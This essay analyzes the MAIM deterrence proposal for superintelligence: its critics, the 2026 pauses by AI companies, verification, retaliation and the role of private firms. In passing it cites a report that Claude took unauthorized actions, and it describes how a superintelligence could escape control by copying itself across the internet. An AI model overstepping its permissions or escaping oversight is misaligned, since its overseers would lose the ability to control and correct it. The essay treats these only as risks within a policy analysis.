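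Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that the United States cannot count on racing undisturbed, because China would attack. If they are right, a failed negotiation leads to unstructured sabotage, so pursuing a treaty without threats is worthwhile only if it has a higher chance of success. The ranking again depends on how likely states are to sabotage each other by default.

### The companies that slowed down

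Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that "voluntary industry pauses" could not stop governments from wanting AI for military dominance. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or pausing some of their work, though Axios noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that neither was stopping.

Both companies went further on 30 November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than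 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, the delay used up an eighth to a quarter of the lead.

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on these limits and would need safeguards before each increase.

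Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company will give up some time without a threat of sabotage, which counts against any claim that competitors never restrain themselves. The delay is weaker evidence about a moratorium, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. OpenAI's proposal binds nobody yet. The company also writes that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable AI, much as Hendrycks and colleagues predicted.

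The delay also shows the problem of verification. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose this. A foreign government would want better evidence, particularly as Anthropic is using the time to make its weights harder to steal. Better security may be wise, but it also makes a project harder for rivals to watch.

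#### Restraint backed by law

Amodei does not expect voluntary action to be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access to check whether companies kept their promises. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, similarly told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". These views support Hendrycks and Khoja on the need for detection and enforcement, but with auditors and American law in place of spies and saboteurs.

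Amodei's proposed law includes a mandatory wait before a company can use a new model to improve the next one. The wait is aimed at much the same danger as the recursion redline. In *AI*, a newsletter post about the plan, Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

A fixed wait would slow a recursion much more than it would slow ordinary research. If a company takes 90 days to develop each model, a 14-day wait makes the cycle only 16 percent longer. If AI cut the 90 days to nine, the company could produce about 40 generations a year without a wait, 16 with a 14-day wait and five with a 60-day wait. This assumes that the company needs its newest model to make progress and can't keep working with older ones during the wait.

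No government can impose such a law on both the United States and China. Amodei also wants the two countries to coordinate, and in his second essay he welcomes the hotline they set up in September 2026 for reporting AI incidents. But the hotline does not limit anyone's research, and China has dismissed American calls to slow down.

The companies are also showing restraint while the United States is ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The original paper's harder case is a close race between governments, in which a pause could mean losing. The events of 2026 don't test that case. An American speed limit might make such a race less likely by giving China some assurance that no recursion was under way, but only if Beijing trusted the evaluators' reports.

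## Which objections did the replies leave unanswered?

In their September essay, Hendrycks and Khoja answer some objections directly and treat others as complaints about the race to superintelligence. They say little or nothing about five more. In the table, "reframed" means they accept the problem but deny that it counts against MAIM.

| Objection | Result | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Leading states are too close for one to dominate | Answered | A recursion could widen a small gap |
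| MAIM lacks the assured retaliation behind MAD | Answered | Sabotage comes first and needs no retaliation |
| A state that gives in loses its AI programme anyway | Answered | It can switch to less risky methods |
| MAIM has no redline | Answered | A recursion is one |
| A recursion would be too fast to stop | Answered | Most projections say months to years |
| Few people see building superintelligence as a grave escalation | Conceded | Norms will change |
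| The paper blurs a forecast with a recommendation | Conceded | Only by an unnamed defender |
| MAIM is less stable than MAD | Conceded | Only by the same defender |
| States cannot see how far a rival has got | Reframed | Any race has this problem |
| Sabotage only delays a project | Reframed | Delay is useful |
| Threatening sabotage is coercive | Reframed | It is self-defence |
| A state could promise massive retaliation | Not taken up | The unnamed defender finds this plausible |
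| Threats need the transparency they are supposed to win | Not taken up | None |
| Projects must be open to rivals but closed to thieves | Not taken up | The original paper has a partial answer |
| Companies make most US development decisions | Not taken up | None |
| MAIM fixes the current balance of power | Not taken up | None |

A reply can address an objection and still be weak. For example, a recursion that lasts "months to years" may leave rivals very little time to notice it and agree on a response.

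### Promising to retaliate

MAIM works only if the leading state tolerates some exposure to sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could refuse. It could commit in advance to massive retaliation against saboteurs, harden its AI projects, and make it hard for rivals to judge how far its research has got or where to strike. They call this strategy risky, but say it "isn't obviously riskier" than MAIM without strong coordination on redlines and escalation ladders. The strategy would also keep a decisive American victory possible.

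These measures reinforce one another. Suppose again that China's leaders rate the harm from American domination at 100 and the harm from a nuclear war at 200. On those ratings, an attack that is less likely to prevent domination justifies less risk of nuclear war.

| State of the American project | Chance that an attack prevents domination | Added risk of nuclear war worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
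| Exposed and visible | 60% | 30 percentage points |
| Hardened | 40% | 20 percentage points |
| Hardened, and so well hidden that half of attacks hit the wrong target | 20% | 10 percentage points |

It is hard to believe that the United States would start a nuclear war over a datacenter. But if the project were hardened and hidden, China would hold back even if it thought the chance of such a war was only slightly above one in ten.

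Unlike MAIM, which uses threats to put AI projects at risk, a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues would use them for protection. Baum and colleagues suggest that credible threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars apply nuclear history to AI, discusses the two proposals together.

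Which approach is more peaceful depends on how far ahead one state can get. If the AI powers stay roughly level, they can leave one another's datacenters alone without much fear. If one of them is about to pull far ahead, the threat of retaliation protects its project until no one can resist it. The threat also doesn't stop a developer from losing control of its AI.

The unnamed defender who commented under Wildeford and Delaney's article accepts that a state that wanted to subvert MAIM would have "several attractive ways to do so", including all of these measures. The defender calls a threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and can imagine other states one day seeing such behaviour as an act of war. A rival can bomb a bunker under construction, but it is hard to see what it could do about a threat made in a president's speech, which offers no physical target.

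Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to an answer when they warn that "an opaque, heavily hardened race" would invite panic. They also think a state that hardens its project under growing pressure confirms its hostile intentions. Neither point addresses the promise of retaliation. MAIM relies on small attacks to warn a rival before anyone resorts to large ones, but Hendrycks and Khoja do not explain why a state would begin with a small attack if it expected an overwhelming response.

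But the secrecy in this counterstrategy could defeat its purpose. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling's view that a threat must come with reassurance that the other side will not suffer anyway if it complies. China would have little reason to spare an American project that it expected to destroy Chinese independence.

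Delaney suggests that anyone who wants the United States to race should look for both a credible promise of severe retaliation and credible ways to convince China that the United States doesn't plan to crush it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes what other governments might fear as "trampling", in which the leading country uses its advantage to undermine their countries' survival. Those governments are much harder to reassure about a project they cannot see.

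### Threats that depend on transparency

One objection in Abecassis's essay for MIRI is that a state cannot credibly threaten sabotage to obtain inspections unless it already has them. Hendrycks and Khoja do not mention this objection.

They do imply a way out, because they expect inspections to replace spying gradually. A state might use limited intelligence to make a crude threat, use that threat to gain some access for inspectors, and then use what they learn to make a more precise threat. The process can start from espionage, so it isn't strictly circular. But the early threats would rest on poor evidence, and a threat works badly if it might also be carried out against a state that has done nothing wrong.

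Suppose again that slower research with people in charge is worth 50 to a state, that a recursion is worth 100, and that successful sabotage reduces either to zero. Rivals sometimes mistake the slower research for a recursion and destroy it.

| Chance that rivals destroy the slower research by mistake | Chance of stopping a recursion needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 0% | More than 50% |
| 20% | More than 60% |
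| 40% | More than 70% |

Rivals with poor intelligence therefore need sabotage to be more reliable, even though poor intelligence also makes it harder to find the right target.

A state could also break the circle by making the refusal of inspections a redline. It can always tell whether a rival has admitted its inspectors, so it would not need to know what was happening inside the datacenter. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to proposing this when they say that a rival that dismisses demands for transparency has revealed its intentions.

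Lonergan distinguishes deterrence, which aims to preserve the status quo, from compellence, which aims to change what another state is already doing. Demanding entry to a rival's datacenters is compellence, since the great powers do not now inspect each other's AI projects. Strategists generally consider compellence harder than deterrence. A government that opens its datacenters after a threat has visibly given in, while one that holds back from a recursion can say it never planned one.

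Refusing inspection is also poor evidence of guilt. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq after accusing it of failing to cooperate fully with weapons inspectors, and then found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Saddam Hussein later told American interrogators that he had not wanted Iran to see how weak Iraq was. A country whose AI was less advanced than it claimed might turn inspectors away for a similar reason.

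American analysts have begun to ask what evidence an attack would require. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, described a report that calls for the United States to start preparing drills in response to China's AI development. The Shanghai news outlet 看看新闻 covered the report in a hostile article, *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026). It identified the report's writer as Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security and said he wants the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to begin assessing what intelligence they would need for a military strike on datacenters that train and run Chinese AGI.

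If Stokes is right that this work has yet to begin, Washington is far from being able to make a precise threat. The reaction in Shanghai was also discouraging. According to the outlet's headline, an AI expert attributed such talk to American desperation. One commentator's response is weak evidence about Beijing's response, but it shows how easily a Chinese audience could take a warning for bluster.

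### Open to rivals, closed to thieves

MAIM requires AI projects to stay exposed to rival powers. The nonproliferation part of the same plan requires states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals. Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss how a project could meet both requirements.

The original paper offers a partial answer by proposing security that stops well-financed terrorists but not superpowers. Hendrycks and colleagues present this partly as the realistic choice, under the heading "Superpower-Proof Information Security Is Implausible". If nobody can keep a superpower out anyway, a project loses little by staying exposed to one.

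This is coherent as long as terrorists are far less capable than superpowers. Careful staff vetting and well-maintained software might stop a criminal gang but only slow a major intelligence service. On RAND's five-level security scale, the third level aims to stop organised criminals and insiders, and the fifth aims to withstand the most capable states. A company could aim for security between those two levels.

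But some attackers fall between criminals and the great powers. North Korea has skilled government hackers, yet it is not one of the powers whose access is supposed to keep the peace. AI could also narrow the gap between criminals and governments. If a model lets a small gang do work that once took a team of state hackers, security that keeps out criminals but not governments this year may not keep out criminals next year.

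Rival states that steal a model could also let it leak to criminals. Suppose the developer and three foreign intelligence services each hold a copy, and each copy has a 5 percent chance of leaking to criminals within a year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 19 percent, compared with 5 percent if only the developer had a copy. Even a developer with excellent protection against criminals would depend on the security of the states that stole its model.

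A more promising approach is for the developer to guard the weights closely but leave the power supply and the buildings exposed. A rival that wants to stop a project has to be able to see it and disable it, but does not need a copy of the weights. Inspections by an AI that reports only whether a project is dangerous might then give rivals enough visibility, though the paper describes such inspections as speculative.

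The drawback is that strong protection for the weights would probably also make a training run harder to corrupt. Rivals would lose one of the milder forms of sabotage and have to rely more on power cuts or missiles. Partly for this reason, Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity.

Weak security could also make it easier for an AI to escape human control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself through the internet, like a computer virus. If foreign spies can steal files from a network unnoticed, the network may not contain an AI that hacks better than they do. Hendrycks and Khoja consider loss of control one of the main dangers of a recursion, so they should have weighed this risk in their essay, but they did not.

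### Who is deterred?

Hendrycks and Khoja mostly write about states that pursue superintelligence, but much of their evidence concerns companies. They say most leading AI companies are "in fact planning for a recursion" and support this with quotations from Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. A Chinese threat against Washington restrains Anthropic or OpenAI only if Washington is able and willing to restrain them.

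Delaney acknowledges that independent companies make many of the key decisions in the United States. He still thinks it is sometimes reasonable to treat the country as one decision-maker, because the government would probably become more involved if China attacked. That may be true once a crisis has begun, but deterrence has to work before anyone attacks, when the companies may still be making the decisions.

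A company and its government could respond differently to the same threat. Suppose success is worth 100 to each. If sabotage works, the company loses 10, while the government loses 100 because it also bears the cost of a wider conflict. The government would do better to stop if sabotage had more than a 50 percent chance of working, but the company would do better to carry on unless that chance passed 91 percent.

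The number of companies makes this worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the "unilateralist's curse", in which any of several actors can take a risk, so the least cautious one determines the outcome. In AI Frontiers, Arnold counted at least a dozen American companies developing advanced AI. If each had a 10 percent chance of starting a recursion despite a rival's threats, there would be a 72 percent chance that at least one did. If only four had enough chips, the chance would still be 34 percent.

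Private ownership could also prevent warnings from reaching the government, which cannot change its policy in response to an attack it never hears about. If a training run fails for no obvious reason, the company's engineers will be the first to know, and they might blame faulty chips. Even if they suspected China, the company might keep quiet to avoid alarming its investors.

Lonergan writes that the actors to be deterred may be private firms rather than a rival government, and that firms' interests may differ from governments'. She adds that the variety of actors in cyberspace, only some of them governments, has already made deterrence difficult there.

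Abecassis had noted in April 2025 that a government can avoid a race by doing nothing if it runs the only project, but that doing nothing may let the race continue if companies run the projects. Officials may also fear that stepping in would spoil their country's chance of winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors.

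The obvious remedy is for a government that takes the threat seriously to forbid its companies by law to start a recursion, and to send inspectors to check. The original paper favours lighter control, which may be adequate for most AI research. But a government that cannot stop a recursion at one of its own companies cannot credibly promise a rival that none will happen. China could instead threaten the companies, as Iran did in 2026, but a company cannot sign a treaty on redlines or bind its competitors.

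### Fixing the balance of power

Even a government with full control over its companies might reject the bargain. Wildeford and Delaney warn that accepting MAIM means "locking in the current balance of power" and giving up the chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic, which they think the United States may not want to do. Abecassis doubts that either the United States or China is satisfied with its position. He thinks China clearly intends to match or overtake the United States through science and technology, while Americans may want to use AI to defend Western values against China. He concludes that deterrence between them would be highly unstable.

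MAIM's supporters have described its purpose in different ways. The TIME op-ed told American readers that MAIM was "designed to maintain strategic advantage" and restrict rivals' ambitions. In September, Hendrycks and Khoja presented the threat of sabotage as an effort to "maintain some balance of power". A Chinese official could accept the second aim more easily than the first, but could read both statements.

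American leaders have not sounded eager to accept a stalemate in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and notes his administration's declared aim of "global AI dominance". But the article also notes that the government allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be unusual in an all-out race.

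Another argument is that an American lead would make AI safer. The article recounts Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by spending extra time on alignment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. MAIM would make it harder to build such a lead. The article objects that Aschenbrenner's plan seems to assume China would not start a preventive war first, and that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. The risk of dictatorship at home also weakens Wildeford and Delaney's suggestion that American dominance might spread democracy.

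Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that they want MAIM to last only "for some years" and that states could still compete in trade, conventional weapons and less dangerous AI. But that competition would keep changing the balance of power. If China's economy grew by 5 percent a year and America's by 3 percent, China's would be about 21 percent larger relative to America's after ten years. An American president who expected this might see MAIM as a slow defeat and prefer to race while still ahead. If America's advantage in chips widened its lead instead, Chinese leaders would have the same complaint.

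Domestic politics could also make the bargain fail. Wildeford and Delaney note that opponents may portray any settlement under threat as surrender to blackmail. Delaney later suggested that the United States could avoid this by saying it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. Anthropic gave safety and security as its reasons for delaying its next model in November 2026, so the explanation would be believable. But it might not reassure China, because a country that slows down only for its own reasons can speed up again when it feels ready.

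### Critiques after the September essay

Lonergan published her essay in November 2025, Delaney published his review in December, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* followed in October 2026. A search found no reply in 2026 from Hendrycks, Khoja, Schmidt or Wang.

Lonergan argues that deterring a state from developing a superintelligence is probably harder than deterring it from using military AI in a particular way. A government cannot make a clear threat if it doesn't know concretely what it is forbidding or which signs would show that a rival was close. If everyone expects superintelligence to bring an enormous advantage, no threat may be enough. She also questions whether a state that developed such an AI would necessarily be able to integrate it into its armed forces.

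Lonergan would instead deter specific uses of AI, which could include a cyberattack on nuclear command systems. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument implies that this would be too late, since a state with a superintelligence might no longer fear retaliation. The disagreement is largely about what superintelligence would be like. Lonergan mainly discusses existing technology and doubts that superintelligence will ever appear. Her approach makes more sense if AI remains a tool that armed forces adopt gradually.

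Some of her points support MAIM. She accepts that credible threats against the power supplies, datacenters and chips that AI depends on might influence a rival. She also compares the problem to hacking, which great powers have struggled to deter in general, though they have had more success in deterring specific attacks. By analogy, a threat against a recursion should work better than a general threat against advanced AI.

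Delaney's review is the most sympathetic of the three. He thanks Khoja and others for discussing it, and he repeats some of the September essay's replies, such as that vague redlines can deter. But he treats retaliation and hardening as serious options for anyone who would prefer that the United States race. He also asks whether a successful standoff could last for years or decades without a secret attempt to break out. If the chance of such an attempt were 2 percent a year, the cumulative chance would be about 10 percent over five years and 33 percent over 20, so the authors have good reason to want the standoff to be short.

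*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war to stop another from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity". But it suggests that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. This would be most likely if the rival's AIs were clearly in the middle of an intelligence explosion. MAIM therefore has a timing problem. Few would believe a threat of war early in a project, when rivals have the most time to disrupt it, and by the time the threat was believable, it might be too late to carry out.

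The article also questions whether there is a superintelligence race to deter. It finds little of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race and no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. It warns that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. Preparing to sabotage Chinese projects could add to that pressure, and Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider whether advice on surviving a race might help start one.

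The article's preferred alternative is joint research on AI safety. No state wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Shared research could make an accident less likely, and the article argues it would also signal a wish to avoid a race. But it would not remove the fear of domination, because China could still see a superintelligence that reliably obeyed the United States as a mortal threat.
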